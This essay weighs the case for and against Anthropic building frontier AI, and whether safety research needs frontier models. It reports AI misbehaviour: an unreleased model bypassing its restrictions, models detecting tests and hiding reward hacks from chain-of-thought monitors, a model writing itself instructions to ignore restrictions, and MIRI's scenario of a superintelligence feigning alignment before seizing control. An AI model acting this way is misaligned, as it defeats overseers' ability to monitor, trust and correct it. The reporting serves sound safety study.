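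Academic groups and independent research bodies have smaller budgets still. They can study open-weight models, invent methods that companies are free to copy, and test companies' models and safeguards when a company gives them access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recently ran test attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. Mowshowitz summed up the result as "More work left to do". METR needed OpenAI's permission for this work, but it didn't need a frontier model of its own.

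*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that useful outside research could raise the probability of an AI catastrophe, or p(doom). Suppose a university publishes a good but burdensome safety method. Cautious companies adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead. The essay assumes that companies with better models also improve them faster, so the gap widens and the leading company is more likely to be a reckless one.

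The essay attributes this to weak governance and argues that the field needs a strong advocacy and policy branch as well as researchers. A law that applied the same standard to everyone would remove the advantage of ignoring it. The argument also depends on the method slowing a company down, since a method that barely did would leave cautious companies' competitive position unchanged. The same reasoning applies to burdensome methods that Anthropic publishes, so it gives no special reason to do research inside a frontier company. It gives outsiders a reason to work on making methods less burdensome, though the burden is hard to measure without a product.

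The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, tries to persuade governments and the public instead. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), first published on MIRI's website, argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if companies build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could prevent it. On this view, a careful company gains nothing worthwhile by being in front, because it doesn't know how to make superintelligence safe either.

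MIRI needs no computing power for this, but it does need people to believe it. Bensinger and colleagues cite a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and note that its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field. None of them needed to run a leading company to be heard, but they earned their authority by advancing the technology, in some cases decades ago. An outside organisation can rely on their authority, but would find it hard to build its own.

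Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he hopes campaigners for strict international regulation succeed, though he finds some of them quite ineffective. He thinks their work and Anthropic's help each other. Companies that try modest safety measures are testing rules a government might later impose, and a more frightened public puts more pressure on companies to adopt even modest measures. That outside pressure weakens the claim that influence requires a frontier position, but campaigners would have fewer tested measures to draw on if no careful company were trying them.

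### Aiming for the frontier without products

Safe Superintelligence also wants to escape commercial pressure, but unlike LawZero it intends to build the most powerful AI itself. Early in 2025, it had about 20 employees and said it would release nothing until it had superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. The company discouraged staff from naming it on LinkedIn profiles, and job candidates had to put their phones in a container that blocks radio signals before entering the office.

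The plan makes sense if new ideas matter more than size. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, recounts a November 2025 interview in which Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, and said the field was now returning to research. In an age of research, a small group with a good idea could overtake companies a hundred times its size without selling anything in the meantime.

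By the summer of 2026, the company also needed scale. On 27 July, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment and a long-term partnership that would increase Safe Superintelligence's computing power about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up", Sutskever said. The announcement still described the company as having "one goal and one product". Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* put NVIDIA's investment at about $5 billion and the staff at more than 50. It also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

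In August an investor, Gavin Baker, said the company would launch its first model that month. According to 机器之心, a partner at another of its investors then said he had access to an unnamed model that would be the most important release of the year, and people guessed it was Sutskever's. By mid-November the company had released nothing. If it launches a language model before it has superintelligence, it will have abandoned the plan it described in 2025.

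Safe Superintelligence shows that a company can raise billions and hire well without a product, a published result or a place in any ranking, at least if one of the most famous researchers in the field runs it. It has not shown that such a company can influence anyone, since it published no research in its first two years. Rivals had no technique to copy, and governments learned nothing from it about how advanced models behave. Almost all the good it hopes to do depends on building superintelligence safely, probably before a less careful company does, so it needs to be first far more than Anthropic does.

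## The case that competing at the frontier does more harm than good

A company can gain influence by building frontier models and still leave the world worse off than if it had not built them. Critics who believe this of Anthropic often give several reasons at once. Some concern particular things Anthropic has done, and better conduct would answer them, but others would apply even to a company that kept all its promises. In the autumn of 2026, a resignation and a public statement brought both kinds of criticism to a much larger audience.

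### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data and gains most of its general ability. He mainly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reported that his post had more than 170 million views within days.

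Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understand the stakes, he said, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. Amodei says Anthropic is instead running a race to the top. One former employee's impression can't settle what a company of thousands believes, but it suggests that Amodei's distinction may matter less to the people training the models than it does in his essays.

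Coxon gave up money to say this, since he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. In *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article hostile to Coxon, amuseonx points out that he answered "No, not yet" when WIRED asked him whether the company was cutting corners, and complains that he produced no hidden memo or incident. The complaint is fair if someone cites the resignation as proof of misconduct. But Coxon was objecting to what the two companies are trying to build, and he could be right about that even if Anthropic had followed all its own rules.

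Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) According to Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought the risk from current models was low and worried mainly about recursive self-improvement. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down.

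Some observers saw self-interest in these responses. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), both companies treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed investors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

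On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long. The signatories write that Anthropic is racing to be first to build AI that improves itself, even though the company warns that such AI could slip out of people's control and put too much power in too few hands. They accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must "reject its reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

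At least 80 people had signed when the statement appeared, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). CAIS counted more than 1,000 within a week. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

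Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything". Their range of views makes the statement striking but harder to interpret. Verdon and PauseAI can't both object to Anthropic for building superintelligence too quickly. Verdon is more likely to object to the rules Anthropic has lobbied for. So the signatures show that many eminent people distrust Anthropic, but not that a thousand people think its competing at the frontier does net harm. A few signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic.

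Other critics did not sign the text. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought it went too far, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Hendrycks said some organisations agreed in private but would not sign because they feared damaging their relationships or losing funding.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Amodei had answered the charge of empty branding a month earlier, in the reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, by listing safety choices that had cost the company business. Its filters against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries. A company that wanted only a reputation for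 safety could have earned one while giving up less business. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations compelled several of them.

Most of the signatories' second sentence would not apply if Anthropic had kept all its pledges, including the commitment to pause that it dropped in February, and had lobbied only for stronger laws. The first would still apply, because it describes the company's strategy.

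### Making the race look acceptable

In a video debate in October 2025, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira called Anthropic one of the worst offenders at "tractability washing". He meant that when worried experts build a dangerous technology, they make its dangers look solvable with enough care. Albergotti quoted his reasoning in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025): "if they’re building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but he called its mission hypocritical because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem.

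Someone who sees Anthropic both warn about AI and build it can conclude that the danger must be manageable, or the company would have stopped. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks Anthropic has taught the public this. Elmore's *Anthropic delenda est* calls it possibly the "most insidious" AI company, because it popularised the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it. Elmore thinks nobody should build superintelligence without public consent and a scientific consensus that it is safe.

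The other conclusion is that the warnings are insincere. In the same month as Shapira's debate, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning Clark was frightening people to get rules that would favour his company. Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. But Sacks could not have made the same accusation against a researcher with nothing to sell.

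Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and opposed Shapira in the debate, defended Anthropic only in part. He thought it was well placed to work on the safety problem, but needed to tell governments that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence. On this view, a company can take part in a race without endorsing it, as long as it says clearly that the race should stop.

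Two of Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei and Jared Kaplan, joined more than 1,000 AI workers in backing an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). But Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Until he does, a politician can reasonably conclude that Anthropic thinks building superintelligence is acceptable if people do it carefully.

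It is hard to tell how much harm this does. OpenAI and Google were building advanced AI before Anthropic existed and did not need its example to continue. The harm would come mainly from its influence on undecided people, such as legislators considering a ban. Anthropic's position also sometimes gives a warning more force. Campaigners had predicted human extinction for years, but Coxon and Hubinger got worldwide attention partly because they worked at a company building the technology.

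Better conduct would not answer Shapira's objection, and might strengthen it. A company that had kept all its promises could make the race look respectable in a way that one with a record of broken promises can't, and its rivals would then have a better excuse to keep racing.

### When the best available practice is not enough

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic draws rivals towards better practices, but he objects that Anthropic's own practices, the "top" of the race to the top, are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, rivals who copied everything Anthropic does would still be unprepared, and all the companies would still be racing.

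The good Anthropic does by spreading its safety measures depends on how well those measures work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals' usual methods carry a 30% chance of catastrophe, and Anthropic's example persuades all of them to match its own standard. If that standard lowers the chance to 2%, Anthropic has done enormous good, even if its presence also made the field move a little faster. If the standard lowers the chance only to 27%, that small gain has to make up for whatever time the world lost to prepare. Anthropic influences its rivals equally in both cases, so even good evidence that safety measures spread could not answer Mowshowitz, who wants to know what the measures achieve once they have spread.

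Amodei answers that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this an "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", and thinks Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and he finds Anthropic's technical staff noticeably more serious about the dangers than people at other companies. But in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he describes others at Anthropic who expect to "muddle through" because they run things better than their rivals.

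Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% offers the objection only limited support, because it covers the danger from AI in general, including AI from companies much less careful than his own. Amodei could accept the figure and blame those companies' choices. Still, if Anthropic's alignment science lead expects that much danger after years of the race to the top, the race has not yet made the risks very small.

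Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* made a similar objection to Amodei's policy proposals. Amodei had recommended starting with transparency laws and adding binding rules once there was more evidence, but he also estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away. The article called this gradual approach "dangerously naive", since governments rarely pass two rounds of laws that quickly. By June 2026 Amodei was asking for more, including government power to block model releases. Anthropic's standard for adequate practice can therefore rise, but the models are also becoming more capable.

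Anthropic's second reply does not depend on its practices being good enough. It wrote in June 2026 that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but that if this "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe". Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, objects that under this logic "nothing could make it stop". That is a little too strong, because Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. But Mowshowitz points out that Amodei has not explained how he would know if this had happened.

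Mowshowitz's objection therefore applies to a company that has kept all its promises, if it promised only to follow the best current practice. The objection would be weaker against a company that had promised to stop under conditions outsiders could check, and had kept that promise.

### Who joins, and what they work on

A safety-focused company can also do harm through the people it hires. Some researchers and engineers would never work for a company they considered reckless. If Anthropic's reputation persuades them that they can build frontier models with a clear conscience, the race gains skilled workers it would otherwise lack.

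Amodei gives the best evidence that reputation attracts people. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that "many joined because we were known for some responsible or positive practice". He counts this in the company's favour, as part of the race to the top. But many of Anthropic's recruits must work on making its models more capable, since that is most of what a frontier company does. Olson writes that Anthropic doesn't appear to have many more staff dedicated to safety than its rivals.

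The harm depends on what these people would have done instead. An engineer who would otherwise have trained models at OpenAI adds nothing to the total effort, and may do the same work under better safeguards at Anthropic. Someone who would have stayed in physics or medicine does add to it. So does someone who would have done safety research at a university, and that research also loses a person. Nobody has published figures for how many of Anthropic's staff fall into each group. Coxon's career gives the objection little support, because he worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic.

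According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, researchers outside Anthropic also avoid criticising the company for fear of losing grants or future jobs, because its leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder". The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which could greatly increase their influence over the field.

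"Sole funder" looks like an exaggeration. The article hostile to Coxon lists large grants that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn recommended in 2025, including $516,000 for Encode AI, where Calvin works. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round but does not run the company, and his money evidently did not stop Calvin from publishing a list of Anthropic's failings. The fear of losing a future job is more plausible and fits Hendrycks's account of the organisations that would not sign his statement.

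Anthropic's defenders can reply that people worried about AI risk achieve more inside the companies than outside them. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Governments would probably have paid less attention to the same letter from people who had refused to work in AI.

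But the signatories asked only for preparations, not an immediate slowdown, and most of them presumably went on with their jobs. Coxon asked for more, urging other researchers to think twice about what they were doing and to consider using "this moment to call for different conditions" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is closer to a strike than a petition. Worried employees could have great power over companies that depend on their skills, but only if enough of them were willing to stop work.

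This objection, too, would apply to a company that kept its promises. Such a company would appeal even more to conscientious engineers, so it would probably bring more of them into the race.

### If careful engineering cannot solve alignment

Mowshowitz's criticism of Anthropic's practices doesn't rule out that better practices could be enough. MIRI is more pessimistic, and its essay *The Problem* explains why it expects even careful developers to fail.

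The argument begins with a premise Anthropic also accepts, that developers train a model until its behaviour scores well rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Clark has called the result "more akin to something grown than something made". Many goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers can't be sure which ones a model has learned. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference from people. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to take control, and by definition it would be better than people at finding ways to do it. It would also have a reason to behave well until its developers could no longer stop it.

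That last step is the most damaging for a company like Anthropic. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail, finding the cause and trying again. But in MIRI's view, the first serious failure with superintelligence could leave no chance to try again, and a model might pass earlier tests only because it detected that it was being tested.

Soares told Exame that if he is right, there will be no survivors, whichever company wins the AI race. He compares the race to a bus heading for a cliff and says the driver should brake before the passengers discuss the exact odds of going over. He wants the United States and China to set up international supervision of the most advanced chips so that no company or country can go ahead alone. If he is right, a frontier company can help mainly by persuading governments to stop everyone, including itself.

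Anthropic has never claimed to know that alignment is solvable. In 2023, its *Core views on AI safety* treated the difficulty as an open question and said that if alignment proved nearly impossible, the company's role would be to gather evidence of this and sound the alarm. Anthropic and MIRI therefore disagree partly about whether it is already time to do so. After Coxon's resignation, Hubinger acknowledged that Anthropic has no clear solution for aligning superintelligence, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic sees this as a reason to keep studying the problem, though MIRI would consider it reason enough to stop.

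Others in the industry reject the premise that such powerful systems are near. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit and uses Anthropic's models, told Olson that bottlenecks on intelligence will take years to resolve. If he is right, engineers will have more time to learn from weaker systems.

The choice between these positions depends heavily on the odds of catastrophe. Someone who puts them at 10 or 20% and expects rivals to continue anyway can coherently join the race to reduce them. That reasoning fails if catastrophe is close to 100% likely, because the small improvements a participant might make would not save anyone. MIRI's argument shows how careful developers could fail without noticing, which is a serious reason for caution, but it doesn't show that failure is nearly certain. Evidence from current models can't settle the question either, because the argument is about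 systems that could defeat the people testing them.

If MIRI is right, even a company that sincerely promised to stop at the first sign of danger could build a fatal system, because its tests might never show that sign.

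## Does safety research need the most capable models?

In 2023, Anthropic argued that safety researchers can't learn what they need from existing models, so an organisation that cares about safety has to work at the frontier. This is its oldest reason for building new models. Researchers can now check much of the argument, because they have three more years of models to study and anyone can download some of the good ones.

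### The argument of 2023

Anthropic started its *Core views* essay from the belief that safety research has to be experimental, because an AI system might fail in too many ways for anyone to work out by reasoning alone. It gave four reasons why small models don't teach researchers enough, while granting that the need for experiments doesn't by itself require frontier models.

Many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability. A model can't deceive its developers, for example, until it understands something about its own situation. Some safety methods also work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. Small models do both badly, so a failed test on a small model is weak evidence against the method.

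Another reason is that researchers mostly worry about models that don't exist yet, so they need to know how behaviours and methods change as models grow. The last reason is that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected this to be possible only with large models.

All four are reasons why safety research needs large models, but the essay treats them as reasons why it needs frontier models. In 2023 the two were close enough that the difference hardly mattered, but it matters now because a model can be far more capable than any that existed then and still be months behind the best.

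In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. By contrast, he called today's models an almost endless "gold mine". This supports the claim that serious dangers appear only in capable systems. It also suggests that Anthropic's early years near the frontier taught it less about those dangers than was hoped in the 2023 essay. If researchers mainly need a model that has passed some threshold of ability, that model is still worth studying after a rival releases a better one.

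### Which dangers appear only in the newest models

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that had earlier disproved a famous conjecture in geometry got around its instructions and restrictions to finish tasks that staff had given it. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company took the model offline until it had built new safeguards. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, said that new risks can emerge as models work on their own for longer. Researchers could not have found this problem in a model that gives up after ten minutes, and only those at OpenAI could have found it in this unreleased one.

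Models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a long commentary on the safety documents for Google's October model, lists much higher awareness of tests among the main findings. Google could not rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model was approaching a level of stealth at which it might evade human oversight. To learn how to test models that recognise tests, researchers need to study models with that ability.

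Reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without doing the task, for instance by editing the program that marks its work, shows a different pattern. The safety firm Gray Swan measured how often models did this across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, while models from Nvidia, Z.ai, SpaceXAI and Moonshot all had rates of at least 10%. Moonshot and Z.ai publish open-weight models, so a university studying reward hacking may find more of it in a model it can download than in the best model it can rent. However, a benchmark counts only the cheating it detects, and the most capable models may be the best at hiding it.

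More capable models don't necessarily have more control over their written reasoning either. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that can control this text could keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, has more of this control than any current one. Nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet. Even weaker Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's models, which suggests that how a company trains its models matters more here than how capable they are.

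Anthropic's first reason therefore holds for dangers that require long independent work or awareness of being tested. Reward hacking may be easier to study in a weaker model.

### Whether results carry over

The history of interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, supports Anthropic's claim that researchers have to keep testing their methods as models grow. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounted it in *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. In 2023 researchers studied a deliberately simple model with 512 neurons, the small units that do a network's calculations, and found combinations of neurons that seemed to stand for single ideas, such as God. Over the next two years the approach worked much less well on real language models. Different teams mapped the same model differently, and a combination that supposedly meant "God"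 also responded to awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Anyone who studied only the simple model would have been badly misled, but researchers could have discovered these problems on an ordinary full-sized language model without needing the best one.

Two experiments on bad behaviour also gave different results in different models. Another Astral Codex Ten essay, *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, compares them. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in general, for example telling a bored user to try taking random expired medicines. In August 2026 Anthropic trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks it could find, which rewarded cheating. Hacker Opus cheated freely on graded tasks but, like the ordinary model, still refused to help with a terrorist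 plot. It helped only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

A company that had relied on the earlier experiment would have expected Hacker Opus to behave much worse outside graded tasks than it did. But the two teams used different training as well as different models, so the comparison can't establish that the earlier finding failed to carry over because the newer model was more capable. To find out, someone would have to repeat the same training on a range of models, and outsiders could do most of that work with open-weight models.

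Even researchers at frontier companies sometimes study tiny models. Anthropic's staff noticed that many apparent connections inside Claude 3.5 Haiku were never used, and suspected these were a by-product of squeezing many concepts into limited space. They couldn't confirm this in Haiku, so Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a single-layer model, in which they could score how strongly each connection affected the output and whether it helped (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*).

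### Google's training accident

Some things can be observed only while a company is training a model. The best recent example involves models' written reasoning, which Google checks with automatic monitors. Google considers these monitors one of its most effective ways of catching misbehaviour. They work only if the reasoning is written honestly, so Google avoids using their output as a training signal. Punishing a model for writing about cheating might stop it from cheating, but might also teach it to cheat without mentioning it.

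Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which this pressure arose by accident. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. In the results Cheng quotes, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

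Google also did a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

An outside tester who received only the finished model would have seen that its output seldom mentioned cheating, and might well have concluded that it seldom cheated. To find the cause, Google's researchers needed the record of the whole run, knowledge of what the grading covered, and a second run for comparison. Few outsiders get access to any of these.

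But they did not need Google's best model. The run was small and fed into no product. Other researchers have produced similar effects on purpose. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin, Arditi and colleagues gave models questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, and then rewarded them for choosing that answer. After ordinary training, 88% of responses exploited the hint without admitting it. The researchers also tested a partial remedy. When they taught the model to acknowledge such hints before this training, the figure was 6%.

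The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* examined an even less direct pressure. Its researchers gave a model a task it could pass only by tampering with the checking program or reading the answer out of it, and penalised it for mentioning this in its final output. They did not penalise the reasoning itself, but this kind of penalty can still make the reasoning less open. For *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, participants in a mentoring programme worked at an even smaller scale, training small open models on mathematics problems. They found that some settings produced accurate answers alongside reasoning full of nonsense words.

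People outside the frontier companies can therefore discover that a kind of training is dangerous, but not whether it is being used in the runs that produce the most widely used models. They also can't look for faults nobody has imagined. According to Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений*, OpenAI found 27 cases in one training run where a model had added stray instructions to the summaries it wrote for itself, including suggestions to ignore its usual restrictions. In one, the model wrote that it did not have to obey companies or governments. It did not act on that instruction, and OpenAI later fixed the technical fault behind the summaries. An outsider would have had no reason to design an experiment to test for this, and no access to the training run where it appeared.

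### Neurons in models anyone can download

Interpretability gives outsiders a better chance, because an open-weight model lets them inspect every neuron. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been mostly wrong in their long-held belief that individual neurons could not be interpreted. They had believed this because a single neuron might respond to several unrelated things. The famous example is a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes.

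He then examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counted these two sides separately. He estimated that roughly 90% of the sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what one counts as a single job and how much weak activity one includes.

Cammarata had mainly asked what each neuron is for. The following month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, published a related result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output on a given occasion, and found that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, pushes the model towards the word "John" when the text is about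 either of two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

The 90% and 1% figures measure different things. A neuron could have three jobs in three kinds of text but do only one at a time, in which case it would fail Cammarata's test and pass Shone and Dunlap's. Both results suggest that neurons are more readable than most of the field had thought.

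The choice of which model to study is better evidence about who needs a frontier model than either number. Goodfire has no frontier model of its own, but Anthropic does, and its researchers still studied an open-weight one. Their second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, covered safety uses, again in open-weight models. Studying neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had trained into a model. It also helped show that most of the methods the two researchers tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge only hide that knowledge. This finding would matter to a government deciding whether to trust such methods, and any well-equipped university could have made it.

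Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used another open model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish a passage that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a stricter test than asking whether a description sounds plausible.

Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. In 2023 his team could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with the help of modern AI tools, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The criteria have changed as well as the tools, and Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* cautions against taking this kind of increase as a direct comparison. But the model studied was the same. Some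 safety research may need the best models mainly as assistants, which anyone with a budget can rent.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, is less impressed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him calling Cammarata's work "not a significant update to the big picture". He worries that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does can't guarantee that they understand all of it, since a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with others. It is also too early to say whether the approach works on the best closed models. Cammarata reports similar results in Kimi K3, which was close to the frontier when it came out, so outsiders can test the approach themselves on models of most sizes, though not on whatever the leading companies have done differently since.

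### How far behind outsiders are

How much this disadvantages outsiders depends on how long they have to wait for a comparable model. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The newest figure is smaller, with *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) putting Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

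Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some of the abilities that worry safety researchers most. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in skill at cyberattacks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI institute had put that gap at four to seven months two months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months in an ability unrelated to cyberattacks, reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture.

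These waits are short by the standards of academic research. Even if some methods work only on large models, as Anthropic claims, outsiders can now try them, because the best open-weight models can do long tasks that no model available in 2023 could do. But for several reasons, the published figures make the outsiders' position look better than it is.

One obstacle is hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scored about ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted came with a full account of its training data, so even a group that can run one of them can't trace how it came to behave as it does.

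All these estimates also compare open models only with closed models that companies have released. OpenAI's misbehaving model was unreleased, and staff had been using it for weeks before anyone outside the company heard about the problem. People inside these companies therefore work with models that are further ahead of open ones than any public ranking shows.

A delay of a few months also matters more when dangers develop quickly. Amodei feared in September that within six to twelve months, a swarm of badly behaved agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If a new danger took that long to grow from a first warning sign into a disaster, researchers who had to wait four to seven months for an open-weight model that showed the sign would lose at least a third of that time, and possibly all of it.

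### A capable model, access to training, or a company

Safety researchers may need three things, and the case for a company like Anthropic depends on which they need. For much interpretability research, and for experiments on how training can corrupt a model, they need a capable model that they can examine internally and retrain. Open-weight models provide this, after a delay and at some expense.

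Researchers need access to a frontier model's training process to find out what went wrong in that particular model, as with Google's accident and OpenAI's stray instructions. In principle, they don't have to own the model to get this access. Anthropic has promised it to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company almost as employees do. METR or a university could also publish a discovery like Google's if a company let their researchers see the same records.

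Ownership also gives a company control over research and deployment. An owner decides which safety experiments get scarce computing power and whether to train a deliberately corrupted model such as Hacker Opus. It can take a dangerous model offline, as OpenAI did, and install fixes that an outside group could only recommend. The *Core views* essay similarly said that research was not enough, and that Anthropic also needed to learn how to build the latest safety research into real systems quickly.

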